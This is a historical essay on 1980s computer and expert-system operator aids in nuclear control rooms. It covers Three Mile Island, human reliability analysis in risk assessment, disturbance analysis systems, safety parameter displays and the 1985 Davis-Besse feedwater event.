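# Expert-system operator aids in nuclear control rooms of the 1980s and their treatment in risk analysis

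## The control room at Three Mile Island and the risk models of the time

An operator aid in a nuclear power plant is a computer system that selects, interprets or explains plant data for the control room crew, or recommends actions, while the crew keeps control. Reactor vendors, electric utilities and research institutes built many of them in the 1980s. The simplest put a few important readings on one screen. The most ambitious were expert systems, programs that draw conclusions by applying stored if-then rules, taken from human experts, to the available facts. The accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 made much of this work urgent. During the accident, a trained crew failed for more than two hours to recognise that the reactor was losing its cooling water.

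In the same years, engineers were learning to estimate the risk of such accidents, including the risk from human failure. An aid that helps a crew ought to lower that estimate, but it is harder to say by how much and on what evidence.

### What the crew saw

The accident began at about four in the morning, when the pumps that feed water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor's cooling water, so temperature and pressure in the reactor coolant system rose. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that operators use to control the pressure of the whole system. The reactor shut down about eight seconds into the accident and the pressure fell again, but the valve stuck open when it should have closed. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*,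 reconstructed what followed for the special inquiry of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator. They built a full-scale mockup of the control room from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions in it. By their timeline, the crew did not recognise that the valve was open until 138 minutes into the accident.

A single red lamp was the crew's main evidence about the valve. It lit when the control system sent the valve a signal to open and went out when the system sent a signal to close. The label beside it read "Light on - RC-RV2 open", and the operators had learned to take an unlit lamp as proof that the valve was closed, when it meant only that no signal to open was present. Malone and colleagues point out that a military design standard of the period prohibited using an unlit lamp to signal a completed action and required displays to show the state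 of the equipment rather than the command sent to it.

There was other evidence that the valve was open, but all of it took some interpreting. The discharge pipe had no flow meter, so the crew had to infer flow from the pipe's temperature, which was near 280 degrees Fahrenheit, compared with about 220 for the neighbouring safety valves. The operators expected the pipe to be hot because they knew of earlier leakage there and the valve had just opened for good reason, and nobody had told them how large a difference was too large. The relief valve emptied into a drain tank, and the plant's procedure listed that tank's pressure and temperature as primary symptoms of a failed valve. However, the tank's gauges were on a panel outside the main operating area, with no chart recorder to show a trend.

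The pressurizer level misled the crew more seriously. The plant had no instrument for the water level in the reactor core, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer. With the pressure falling and an opening at the top of the pressurizer, water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam displaced water into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the system as a whole lost water. The level passed its normal upper limit of 260 inches within three and a half minutes, and an hour into the accident it stood between 375 and 390 inches on a 400-inch scale. Operators had learned that water in the pressurizer meant water over the core, and that they should never let the pressurizer fill completely, a condition they called "going solid". High-pressure injection, the emergency system that pumps in fresh coolant, started automatically at about two minutes, so they cut it back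 a few minutes later. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the official inquiry under John Kemeny, they reduced the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission judged that if the crew had left injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

The written procedure for a loss of coolant did not help because it listed low pressure and low pressurizer level as the symptoms, while at Three Mile Island the pressure was low and the level was high.

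More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and according to the President's Commission the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor told the Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Malone and colleagues add that the alarm panels had no order of priority, and that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels.

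The crew considered these signs but reached the wrong conclusion. Water was collecting in the sump of the reactor building, and the level in one steam generator kept rising after they had shut its valves. They concluded that a tube in that steam generator was leaking and isolated it. The pressure in the building then dropped slightly, which seemed to confirm this, but the stuck relief valve accounted for both the water and the building pressure. The operators did not recognize the difference in pipe temperatures as a sign of a leaking relief valve until 138 minutes into the accident, when they closed the block valve on that line. Building pressure fell at once and reactor pressure began to recover.

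Accounts of the accident differed on whether the crew had too little information or too much. Pollack (1982), writing for the New York Times News Service, reported that experts believed the displays had contained everything necessary but the operators could not sort it fast enough. David Cain, who managed work on diagnostic instruments at the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, told him that a high-quality information system could have prevented the accident. Malone and colleagues put more weight on missing or false readings.

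Within the first hour, the crew at Three Mile Island knew the pipe temperatures that eventually revealed the stuck-open relief valve. A program that weighed them together with the reactor pressure and the condition of the drain tank might well have identified the valve. But a program that took the control-room lamp's signal for the valve's position would have repeated the operators' mistake, and one whose rules for recognising a leak came straight from the plant's procedure probably would have too. Better rules were available in principle. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, with the same rising pressurizer level and falling reactor pressure, and operators there had also interfered with emergency injection. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had analysed the same combination more than a year before the accident. According to the President's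 Commission, neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC passed the lesson on to the utilities.

### Displays, procedures and computer aids

Malone and colleagues concluded that the emergency procedures failed to help operators mainly because they offered no systematic method of diagnosis. They also found that simulators, the best way they knew to teach diagnosis, took up 5 percent of training time. The remedies that followed were better displays, symptom-based procedures and computer aids.

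American regulators required control rooms to have a screen or panel that gathers the variables most important to safety in one place. A symptom-based emergency procedure lets the crew respond to plant symptoms without first identifying the event that caused them. With such a procedure, the crew at Three Mile Island could have started from the falling pressure and the need to keep the core cool, and worked out later where the water was going. A crew with good symptom-based procedures therefore has less need of a machine that identifies the event, which later counted against some of the operator aids. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Review Guidelines for the Safety Parameter Display System* (1984) repeat its instruction to utilities to integrate the new displays with control room design reviews, "function oriented" emergency procedures and operator training.

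The computer aids fall into several types. Disturbance analysis systems match plant signals to stored models of how faults spread, to identify the cause and predict the consequences. Safety parameter display systems show a small set of plant variables from which the crew can see whether the critical safety functions, such as cooling the core, are being maintained. Alarm filters suppress or rank alarms; Pollack described a European one, Halo, that suppressed all but the most important alarm. Signal validation systems check sensor readings against each other, or against a physical model, before a system displays or uses them. Expert systems for nuclear plants were just appearing in 1982, when Pollack previewed two of them, by William Nelson of the research firm EG&G Idaho and William Underwood of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Pollack thought the use of expert systems in plants was years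 away, except perhaps for training. Computerized procedures present the operating procedure on a screen, often with live plant data and automatic evaluation of its steps.

### How risk models counted the crew

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates accident frequencies by combining the frequencies of initiating events with the probabilities of equipment and human failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Procedures Guide*, published in 1983, traces the approach to F. R. Farmer, who proposed in the early 1960s to base reactor safety on the reliability of the equipment that limits an accident's consequences. The first major application was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called by its report number, WASH-1400.

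After the accident, WASH-1400 looked better than its reception had suggested. It had rated small leaks of the Three Mile Island size as much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and as able to lead to the same consequences. The President's Commission calculated from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years American plants had already run, which implies a frequency of very roughly one in 400 per reactor per year. The NRC had not used the study systematically in its reviews. After 1979, official inquiries urged it to do so, and the industry carried out PRAs for plants near large populations, including Indian Point and Zion.

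The central part of a PRA is the event tree, a diagram that starts from an initiating event and branches at each point where a system or a person may succeed or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path. A tree for Three Mile Island would begin with the loss of feedwater. It would then branch on whether the reactor shut down (it did), whether the relief valve reclosed (it did not), whether injection started (it did) and whether the crew left injection running (they did not). For equipment, analysts usually obtain the branch probabilities from fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts.

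Analysts estimate the probabilities on the human branches with human reliability analysis (HRA), the part of a PRA that identifies human failures and estimates how likely they are. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task in a defined situation. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how analysts of the time estimated it. The analyst visits the plant, talks through the procedures with the people who use them, breaks each task into steps and draws a small tree of the errors possible at each step. The analyst then gives each error a nominal probability, usually from the NRC's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, and adjusts it for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, training or display quality that make error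 more or less likely. Further adjustments allow for dependence between errors and for the chance that somebody notices an error in time.

Human reliability analysis (HRA) separates diagnosis, which is recognising what is wrong and deciding what to do, from execution, which is carrying the action out. At Three Mile Island, the crew took 138 minutes to suspect the relief valve, after which closing the block valve was easy. Correct execution could also do harm. About 101 minutes into the accident, the operators stopped the last of the main coolant pumps because the pumps were vibrating and the operating procedure required it, which ended forced circulation through the core.

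The methods were weakest at diagnosis. Bell and Swain wrote that analysts mostly examined errors in following directives, such as skipping a step in a written procedure, and only occasionally considered actions outside the procedures. They conceded that errors of diagnosis and decision could weigh heavily in a PRA, and that relatively little was known about them. Most of the Handbook's probabilities were extrapolated from similar tasks in other industries, and its uncertainty bounds were based on judgment. Unless otherwise stated, its values were for normal operation, a favourable level of stress and staff with at least six months in their posts, so analysts of emergencies depended a good deal on adjustments to them. For diagnosis, Bell and Swain referred readers to new models in the 1983 edition. The best known of these are time-reliability curves, which relate the chance of a correct diagnosis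 to the time available.

A small calculation shows what is at stake for an operator aid. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real plant. Suppose that an initiating event occurs with a frequency of 0.01 per year, or once in a hundred years, and that the crew fails to respond correctly with a probability of 0.01. If nothing else stands between that failure and damage to the core, the sequence has a frequency of

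0.01 per year × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in ten thousand years. Now install an aid that halves the crew's failure probability, to 0.005. The frequency of the sequence also halves, to 0.00005 per year. An analyst who writes the lower figure into the PRA has given the aid risk credit, a reduction in estimated risk that the analyst allows because a given system or measure is in place. Whether an analyst may grant an aid that halving is the central question about the operator aids of the 1980s.

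The benefit is smaller when diagnosis and execution are counted separately. If 0.008 of the crew's 0.01 failure probability comes from diagnosis and 0.002 from execution, an aid that halves diagnosis failures but does nothing for execution leaves 0.006, and the frequency of the sequence falls by 40 percent instead of 50. To reach the full halving, the aid would have to cut diagnosis failures from 0.008 to 0.003. This calculation also leaves out cases where the aid leads a crew to abandon a correct diagnosis. Jerrold Kaplan, whose company Teknowledge designed expert systems, told Pollack that people had trouble imagining "a computer program that can make a mistake without having a bug in it". An expert system can make such mistakes because it reproduces those of the experts who supplied its rules. A PRA that gave such a system credit would need a figure for its wrong advice as well as its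 right advice.

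## Disturbance analysis systems

Disturbance analysis systems used a computer to assemble the kind of scattered evidence that the crew at Three Mile Island had failed to put together. Engineers worked out in advance how particular faults spread through the plant and stored the patterns. The computer compared incoming signals with these patterns and displayed the original fault, called the prime cause, the consequences to expect if nobody intervened, and, where one remedy was clearly right, the corrective action.

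Disturbance analysis predates the Three Mile Island accident. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board installed computers that analysed alarms with fault trees at its Oldbury station, commissioned in 1968, and later at Wylfa and Hinkley Point B. In 1976, tests at the Halden research reactor in Norway showed that a fuller version could work. In December 1979, eight months after the accident, American and German-Norwegian teams described working systems at a specialists' meeting in Munich hosted by the Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), West Germany's reactor safety organisation. The papers are in GRS's *Procedures and Systems for Assisting an Operator* (1980).

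### How a cause-consequence tree works

The American paper came from C. H. Meijer of the reactor maker Combustion Engineering, B. Frogner of Systems Control Inc. and A. B. Long of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which had paid for the work since 1976. They called their models cause-consequence trees. To build one, an engineer starts from an unwanted event, such as a reactor shutdown on low water level, and asks which events lead to it, in what order, with what minimum delay between them, and whether all must occur or any one is enough. The engineer then asks the same questions about each of those events, until reaching basic faults or detail of no further interest.

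The reasoning resembles that of the fault trees in a PRA. A fault tree can include any failure the analyst thinks of, but a cause-consequence tree must rely on the plant's existing instruments. If no instrument detects a basic fault, the engineer must find a combination of other readings that only this fault produces.

Each observable point in the finished tree holds a variable and the condition required of it (high, low, on, off), and many also hold a message for the crew. The American system sampled the plant's signals once a second and started an analysis whenever a variable crossed one of its limits. A message became active when its variable met the condition and the branch below it also matched. If everything matched but too little time had passed, the message became "potentially active" and appeared in a different colour to show what to expect next.

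Meijer, Frogner and Long illustrated this with a made-up tree. Two switches change state at time zero, and the messages at the bottom of the tree become active. A second later the next variable falls below its limit. Another rises above its limit at 11 seconds, and the variable at the top rises above its limit at 41 seconds. The message for the top event appears as a forecast at 11 seconds, which leaves the crew 30 seconds to prevent it. If the events occur in the wrong order, or faster than the model allows, the computer rejects the branch.

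STAR (*Störungsanalyserechner*, or disturbance analysis computer) was a German-Norwegian system at Grafenrheinfeld, a 1,300-megawatt plant then under construction in Bavaria. W. E. Büttner, L. Felkel and colleagues, from GRS and Norway's Institutt for Atomenergi, used the example of a low-pressure feed heater, which warms the water on its way to the steam generators. The pump that drains the heater is out for repair when one of the heater's tubes breaks. The sequence ends in a loss of feedwater, the kind of event that began the accident at Three Mile Island.

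| Event | Source of the information | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Drain pump is off | Plant signal | The heater has lost its normal drain |
| Heater tube breaks | None; inferred from the water level | With the drain pump off, water collects in the heater |
| Water level passes the first limit | Plant signal | The screen can show the prime cause |
| Water level passes the second limit | Plant signal | The control system isolates the heater and routes water around it; the screen warns that the condensate pumps will stop if this bypass fails |
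| Bypass works or fails | The operator's answer to a question | If it works, the plant keeps running; if it fails, the level keeps rising |
| Water level passes the third limit | Plant signal | The main condensate pumps stop, the feedwater tank slowly empties, and the main feed pumps stop |

In the model, a broken tube raises the level only if the normal drain is also out of action, so a rising level with a stopped drain pump points to the tube. The crew can act on this at the first limit, well before the pumps stop. The model is cruder than the table suggests, though, because STAR stored a broken tube as a single event with the loss of one of the spray degasifiers in the feedwater tank, which has the same effect on the heater. The operator was asked about the bypass because the plant's computer received no signal from the bypass valves, although the control room did. The operator answered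 yes, no or "I do not know" on a keyboard. Büttner and colleagues wanted few such questions, since too many would annoy the operator or add to the stress.

### Tests on a simulator and installation in a plant

Meijer, Frogner and Long connected their system to Combustion Engineering's training simulator, which supplied 98 signals. In one test, a level transmitter on a steam generator failed and gave a high water-level reading. A controller acting on such a reading cuts the feedwater, so the real level falls. The screen showed a mismatch between feedwater and steam flow, the failed transmitter as the cause, a low-level alarm as the expected consequence, and the instruction to open the feedwater valve by hand. If the operator did nothing, a second line warned that the reactor would shut down on low level.

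Experienced and trainee operators from several utilities then handled nine such disturbances, with and without the aid, while the simulator instructor recorded when they acted. Without the aid, operators typically responded to the first audible alarm. The aid's first message usually came before that alarm, which gained operators seconds in transients that would shut the reactor down within a minute, and minutes in those that would take five to eight minutes. Operators checked the messages against the ordinary instruments before acting, which is reassuring but uses up some of the time gained.

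These results show the best case, since all nine faults were in the stored models and occurred one at a time, and the simulated signals had no noise. Response times varied widely, which Meijer, Frogner and Long attributed to differences in training, to where operators were standing and to the layout of the messages. They had looked for "only gross indications", and the team that built the aid also ran the trial.

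They also replayed a version of Three Mile Island, with trees built around the state of a few key safety functions, such as coolant inventory and heat removal through the steam generators. The inputs included the temperature and pressure of the relief valve's drain tank. As the simulated accident developed, the screen showed that the auxiliary feedwater valves were misaligned and that the steam generators were no longer removing heat. It also showed the two things the real crew most needed to know, that the relief valve had stuck open and that the coolant was within 50 degrees Fahrenheit of boiling.

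However, the engineers wrote these trees after the accident, for a sequence they already knew. They also disabled the emergency injection pumps before the simulated accident began, so the screen correctly showed them as not operating. The real crew cut back injection that was already running, and a model that checks only whether the pumps are on could miss that, since a throttled pump still runs. The replay therefore supports the claim that a disturbance analysis system could have found the valve, but it gives much less evidence about whether the system would have stopped the crew from reducing the injection.

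The accident led EPRI to plan a more ambitious, plant-wide successor, the Disturbance Analysis and Surveillance System (DASS), which it began studying with the US Department of Energy. Besides recognising disturbances, a DASS was to check key measurements, monitor how the safety systems were lined up, help the crew follow procedures and evaluate control actions before anyone took them. Meijer and Frogner's final report on the first system appeared in 1980, and J. M. Gallagher's feasibility study of the plant-wide one in 1982. In *A Method for Analytical Evaluation of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, Rouse, Kisner and colleagues (1984) reviewed twelve operator aids for the NRC, including a version of DASS called DASS III. They complained about the field's lack of standard terminology and "rather sweeping claims by decision-aid designers".

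STAR went further by running in a real plant. It received data from the plant's supervisory computer over a one-way link, so it could not disturb the plant. Its models covered about 700 events in five systems, all in the non-nuclear part of the plant: the main condensate pumps, the main feed pumps, the start-up and shutdown pumps and two cooling-water systems. GRS and its partners had only begun a long-term evaluation in late 1979, so it was still unclear whether STAR improved safety or output. Independent specialists had cross-checked the diagrams, and the team was testing them during the plant's commissioning. According to the session summary in the GRS proceedings, when the Munich audience asked whether the diagrams were valid, the answer was that this was difficult to say and that future experience would have to settle it.

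### How much of the plant to model

The team behind the first EPRI system identified 63 possible disturbances in two plant systems, 54 in feedwater and nine in component cooling water. They modelled 25 and tested nine with operators. They judged that modelling the rest would duplicate much of the work and add little to a demonstration. That argument is weaker for a working control room, because the crew does not know whether the disturbance they face is one of the 25.

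The main obstacle was the cost of engineering rather than computing power. The models of all 25 disturbances took up 42 kilobytes, and an analysis took two or three seconds on an ordinary minicomputer. But somebody had to study each system, its operating modes and its instruments, and then draw, check and tune the trees. Meijer, Frogner and Long hoped that similar plants could share the cost. Büttner and colleagues also wanted to move models between similar plants, but warned that no general-purpose plant model existed and that each plant's own circuit diagrams and system descriptions were indispensable.

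In *Establishing Goals and Functions for a Plant-Wide Disturbance Analysis and Surveillance System* (1981), written for EPRI, Rumancik, Easter and Campbell of the reactor maker Westinghouse distinguished the scope of the models (how many plant systems and pieces of equipment they cover) from their depth (how much detail they include for each). They developed a process that let the design team control both and still produce a diagnostic tool that operators would find helpful during unexplained transients. Without such a process, scope and depth can grow indefinitely, since almost every system in a plant depends on others and every component has parts that can fail.

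STAR's designers aimed to include every disturbance that could eventually affect the water level in the steam generators, so their models were incomplete while they still lacked the steam lines, the turbine and the deionised water supply. This rule also left out the reactor's own cooling system, where the leak at Three Mile Island was. The first EPRI system had a similar bias. Its original purpose was to keep plants generating, and at Munich its developers still put availability ahead of safety in their plans for further models. Guarro and Okrent (1981), in *On the implementation of disturbance analysis systems for detection and diagnosis*, examined the use of disturbance analysis on transients that bear on safety. Guarro proposed a different kind of model for this purpose, the logic flowgraph, in his 1983 doctoral thesis.

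Adding depth to a tree does not always help either. Feedwater flow and water level depend on each other, and a tree cannot represent such a loop directly. The same fault can therefore produce different sequences depending on the reactor's starting power, how suddenly the part failed and whether the controllers were in manual. Meijer, Frogner and Long found the component cooling water system much easier to model than feedwater, largely because it had little feedback, even though the engineer who modeled it knew less about it beforehand.

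### Faults the models do not fit

A disturbance analysis system has difficulty with two simultaneous faults because most of its models start from a single fault. The feed heater example covers a stopped drain pump combined with a broken tube, but only because an engineer foresaw that combination. The 63 disturbances identified for the EPRI project can be paired in 1,953 ways, too many to draw a tree for each. Ideally, two separate trees will both match and the screen will show both causes. During testing, however, the developers found that trees interacted and needed tuning. They tried pairs of faults, faults that nobody had modelled, and deliberate power changes that the system was supposed to ignore, and reported "varying degrees of success". They wrote that the diagnosis was correct in most of these extra tests, but gave no count for each kind.

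An unmodelled fault is the harder problem, because the computer cannot display a cause that nobody wrote into a tree. The computer may still be useful if the fault leads into a modelled sequence, for instance by lowering a steam generator's water level in an unforeseen way. It would then correctly forecast a reactor shutdown without identifying the cause. For events that matched no tree, the EPRI system displayed a "second best" message attached to the variable that had crossed its limit, which is little more than an ordinary alarm. An unmodelled fault is most dangerous when its first signs match those of a modelled one, because the crew would then see a definite diagnosis and a recommended action for the wrong fault.

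A Japanese system presented in Munich avoided part of this problem by storing models of normal behaviour instead of faults. K. Yamazaki and colleagues, from three utilities and the manufacturer Hitachi, used simple dynamic models to calculate how each part of a boiling water reactor plant should behave and compared the results with measurements. A growing difference showed that something had changed in that part. They tested the system by adding simulated anomalies to data recorded at a commercial plant and reported that it worked well. Such a system can locate faults that no one anticipated, but it gives the crew less help in finding the cause and the remedy.

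Meijer, Frogner and Long had a rule for failed sensors. If a branch matched at every point except one, the computer could treat the odd reading as a "hole" and still accept the branch. It could not accept two holes in a row, and the recommended limit was one per branch. The rule allowed a diagnosis despite a broken instrument, but it could not distinguish a broken instrument from equipment that failed to respond as the model expected, and the crew would want to know which it was. The rule also did not apply to what they called primary nodes, presumably those where the cause itself enters the tree. If the misleading valve lamp at Three Mile Island had fed a primary node, the rule could not have corrected for it.

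### Naming the fault or judging the plant's condition

All these difficulties come from trying to identify the fault. A crew also needs to know whether the core is covered and cooled, and a computer can often determine that without identifying the fault. Rouse and colleagues made a related distinction in their scheme for classifying aids, which treats monitoring the plant and explaining its state as separate tasks. *Method and apparatus for one-line monitoring*, a patent by Rumancik and Easter, two of the Westinghouse engineers who had worked on the scope of DASS, describes decision trees that use selected plant parameters to show the plant's current status.

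A status tree needs far fewer variables than a library of faults, and it can still detect a fault that nobody foresaw if the fault affects one of those variables. The trees in the Three Mile Island replay were partly of this kind. The warning that the water was approaching boiling would have been correct whether the water was escaping through a relief valve, a broken pipe or a steam generator tube. Safety parameter displays brought this method into the control room.

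The crew still has to find the fault eventually. A warning that the coolant is close to boiling is a reason to keep injecting water, but at Three Mile Island the leak stopped only when somebody closed the block valve on the right line. The case for disturbance analysis is strongest as a way to shorten the search for the cause once the crew has secured cooling. It is weaker as a substitute for monitoring the safety functions, since a wrong diagnosis could lead a crew to neglect them.

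## Safety parameter displays

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every operating American reactor to have a safety parameter display system (SPDS), whereas no regulator required utilities to buy a disturbance analysis system. The lasting version of the SPDS requirement appeared in December 1982 in Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737, the NRC's clarified list of actions arising from the accident. The text, reproduced in the NRC's *Human Factors Review Guidelines for the Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984), calls for a concise display in a convenient place that continuously informs the operators about at least five critical safety functions.

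| Critical safety function | What the crew needs to know | Typical variables in a pressurized water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity control | Has the chain reaction stopped, and is it staying stopped? | Neutron flux, from startup levels to full power |
| Core cooling and heat removal | Does water cover the core and carry its heat away? | Coolant level, margin below boiling, core exit temperature, steam generator pressure |
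| Reactor coolant system integrity | Are the vessel and pipes holding the coolant? | Coolant pressure, level in the containment sump, steam generator level and radiation |
| Radioactivity control | Is radioactivity escaping, and by which path? | Radiation in the stacks, steam lines and containment |
| Containment conditions | Is the building around the reactor sealed and sound? | Containment pressure, isolation valve status, hydrogen concentration |

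The variables in the last column come from *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (Lapinsky, Eckenrode et al., 1989), an NRC staff review that lists sets of variables the staff accepted. Each utility chose its own set, and the staff did not require new sensors. An SPDS therefore mostly gathered readings the plant already had, which at Three Mile Island had been scattered across the panels.

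The NRC compared the display to an aircraft's basic attitude and flight instruments, which let a pilot level a dropping wing before knowing why it dropped. The guidelines accordingly left displays for detailed diagnosis outside the SPDS review. They also exempted the SPDS from the qualification rules for safety-related equipment, but utilities had to train crews to handle accidents both with and without it.

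### How a status tree works

A status tree uses a few variables to give a single assessment of one safety function. In their Westinghouse patent, Rumancik, Easter and their colleague Albert Impink explain why they preferred a tree to a table. An earlier patent had used a table of combinations of readings, each rated for seriousness. But ten variables that can each be low, normal or high give 59,049 combinations, so a designer has to pick out the probable ones. The table then has no entry for an unlikely combination of failures, which may be the one that matters. A tree compares one variable with its limit, and the result determines which variable it checks next. Every possible set of readings leads to some branch, including sets that nobody anticipated.

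Here is a simplified tree for core cooling. Its limits are illustrative, and real trees have more branches.

1. Is the temperature at the core exit above 1,200 degrees Fahrenheit? If so, the function is red, because the fuel is overheating.
2. If not, is the coolant at least 30 degrees below its boiling point? If so, the function is green.
3. If not, does the water in the reactor vessel stand above the top of the core? If so, the function is yellow. If not, it is orange.

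Suppose the coolant is at 600 degrees and 2,150 pounds per square inch. Water at that pressure boils near 647 degrees, so the margin is 47 degrees and the function is green. If a leak lowers the pressure to 1,500 pounds per square inch while the temperature stays the same, the boiling point falls to just below 600 degrees. The margin is gone, and the colour depends on the third question. It is yellow while water covers the core and orange once the level drops below the top of the fuel. If nobody restores the water, the core exit heats up until the function turns red.

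The crew's first task on this path is to get water into the reactor, wherever the leak is. The tree also does not use the pressurizer level, which misled the crew at Three Mile Island. That plant had no gauge to answer the third question, but the answer to the second would have been enough to move the function out of green.

A plant has one tree for each function, and the colours set priorities among them, so a crew with one red function and two yellow ones deals with the red one first. The patent attaches a recommended action to each abnormal result. It also describes a version without a computer, in which an operator reads meters at the branch points of a wired panel and flips switches to light the path. Its inventors called this the simplest and most reliable form, a judgment that looks sound given what happened to the computerized versions.

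The tree does not locate the leak, and it describes only the present, without the forecasts that a disturbance analysis system gives. A small fault can also go unnoticed for a long time, because no colour changes until the fault moves one of the chosen variables past its limit.

### How the displays fared in control rooms

The NRC let utilities install their displays without prior approval so that its reviews would not delay installation. Between July and November 1985 its staff visited six operating plants to inspect the displays, and the NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986) summarised the findings for the industry. Five of the six plants had declared their displays operational, but two of those displays were not. Three plants had serious trouble keeping the system running or supplying valid data. Someone at one of them told the inspectors, "The system has never run for twenty-four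 hours straight without a failure". Some operators said they would not use the display under any circumstances. Three plants had not decided who should watch it in an emergency.

Six plants are a small sample, but the results were no better in a larger review by Lapinsky and colleagues, which covered 57 reactor units that NRC staff had examined between June 1984 and November 1987.

| Requirement | Result among 57 units |
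|---|---|
| Design covers normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | All met it |
| Rapid response | 11 were too slow |
| Convenient location | 17 failed |
| Concise display | 37 met it |
| Enough variables for the five functions | 25 met it |
| Continuous display | 21 met it |
| Procedures and training, with and without the SPDS | 21 met it |
| Reliability | 12 met it |
| Sound human factors design | 12 fully met it |

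The staff had no single measure of reliability, so they combined computer availability (99 percent or better) with the errors and false alarms they saw during the audit and with operators' comments, giving the last two more weight than availability. A system that ran almost all the time could therefore still fail if its numbers were wrong or its users distrusted it. That seems a fair test for a display that operators must trust in an emergency, but it means that the count of 12 is based partly on opinion.

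Most of the defects were mundane. About 30 percent of the systems locked up frequently. Heavy use often caused this, and use was heaviest just after a reactor shutdown, when many people turned to their terminals at once and operators most needed the display. Some systems took 30 seconds to several minutes to respond to a command, so operators could not tell whether the computer was working or had crashed. One screen hung from the control room ceiling, too high to read.

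Nine systems showed wrong information that could mislead a crew. In some, a leak alarm stayed lit permanently because the programmers had forgotten the flow to the pump seals when comparing the water entering and leaving the reactor system. Others signalled a failure to shut down whenever the reactor ran above about 3 to 5 percent power, which was nearly all the time. One system could not raise any of its main alarms until the reactor had shut down. The operators did not know this and thought the system very reliable because they had never seen it alarm. At another plant, a main user of the display believed that a certain colour meant there were too few valid readings to judge a function, when it meant that the function was in jeopardy.

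At several plants, managers told operators not to use the SPDS. Where NRC staff found that a system displayed false information, they told the utility to switch it off. Operators had good reason to ignore such displays, and resistance to computers is an unlikely explanation for the disuse, since operators at plants with reliable systems used theirs every day. Those plants had generally involved operators in the design and tested the display with trained operators in emergency scenarios before declaring it operational. The staff estimated that about three quarters of all plants still lacked a fully operational SPDS more than five years after the 1982 requirement.

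The NRC responded with Generic Letter 89-06, *Task Action Plan Item I.D.2* (1989), issued on 12 April with the review attached. Within 90 days, each utility had to certify that its display met the requirements, commit to a schedule for fixing it, or explain why it could do neither. The NRC excused 12 units whose displays its staff had already verified as fully satisfactory, and pointed out that a relatively simple system could comply.

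Certification left it to the utilities to prove compliance, although some had already declared broken displays operational. Still, in a later paper to the Commissioners, the NRC staff said they had to reopen the SPDS requirement at 18 units that earlier reports had listed as finished, because the replies to the letter were more complete. Some utilities started over, including SCE&G (1990) in South Carolina, which told the NRC that it had installed new hardware and software at its Summer plant and now complied in full.

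These findings concern whether the displays worked and give little evidence about whether a working display helps operators. A simulator trial could test this by giving the display to some crews and only the ordinary panels to others, then comparing how quickly and correctly they restored a failing function. Lapinsky and colleagues report no such trial. Their bibliography lists a 1982 EPRI evaluation of display concepts, but they use none of its results. The tests they credit at the reliable plants had operators use the SPDS in simulated emergencies. Such tests can expose a confusing screen, but they had no crew without the display for comparison. The small trial of EPRI's disturbance analysis system, which used nine faults, had made that comparison. An analyst who wanted to account for the SPDS in a risk study would have found no measured improvement in these reviews.

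### Davis-Besse, June 1985

A serious emergency at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 9 June 1985 might have supplied some evidence, but both channels of the plant's SPDS were inoperable before and throughout the event, according to the NRC investigation team's report, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985).

At 1:35 in the morning, with the reactor at 90 percent power, one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down 30 seconds later. Then both main steam isolation valves closed without a valid cause, which cut off the steam that drove the other pump. An operator tried to start the auxiliary feedwater early but pressed the wrong pair of buttons. The control system responded as if both steam generators had a steam leak, and isolated them from the emergency water supply. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute,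 but both auxiliary pumps had tripped by then and the isolation valves would not reopen from the control room. Steam generators of this design can boil dry in as little as five minutes. By 1:44 the crew had no way left to restore feedwater from the control room, and equipment operators ran to start the pumps and open the valves by hand.

Once both steam generators were dry, the emergency procedure required the crew to cool the core by "feed and bleed", pumping fresh water into the reactor system and letting hot coolant escape through the relief valve and vents. The procedure counted a steam generator as dry when its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and falling, or its level was below 8 inches. The control room's level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, and no recorder showed the trend in pressure. The NRC team noted that the SPDS was supposed to provide these data. According to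 the plant's computer records, both steam generators met the test at 1:48:51, but the crew did not know it. Water from a startup pump, which the assistant shift supervisor had brought back into service in about four minutes, first reached one of them at 1:51:30.

It is not clear that a working display would have led the crew to start feed and bleed more than two and a half minutes before that water arrived. The shift supervisor knew that he had lost all feedwater. When the coolant leaving the reactor reached 591 degrees, an operator recommended feed and bleed, and at about the same time the operations superintendent told the supervisor by telephone to prepare for it unless an auxiliary pump was cooling a steam generator within a minute. He held off because the method would release radioactive coolant inside the containment building and keep the plant shut for days, and because he was waiting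 for his crew to recover the pumps. They did, and the coolant stayed adequately below boiling throughout. A red signal for heat removal, with the required action beside it, would probably have made delay harder than a needle near the bottom of a long scale did, but he hesitated more because of the effects of feed and bleed than because he doubted the plant's condition. In its letter releasing the investigation, the NRC warned that more failures, more errors or a slower recovery could have made the consequences far different.

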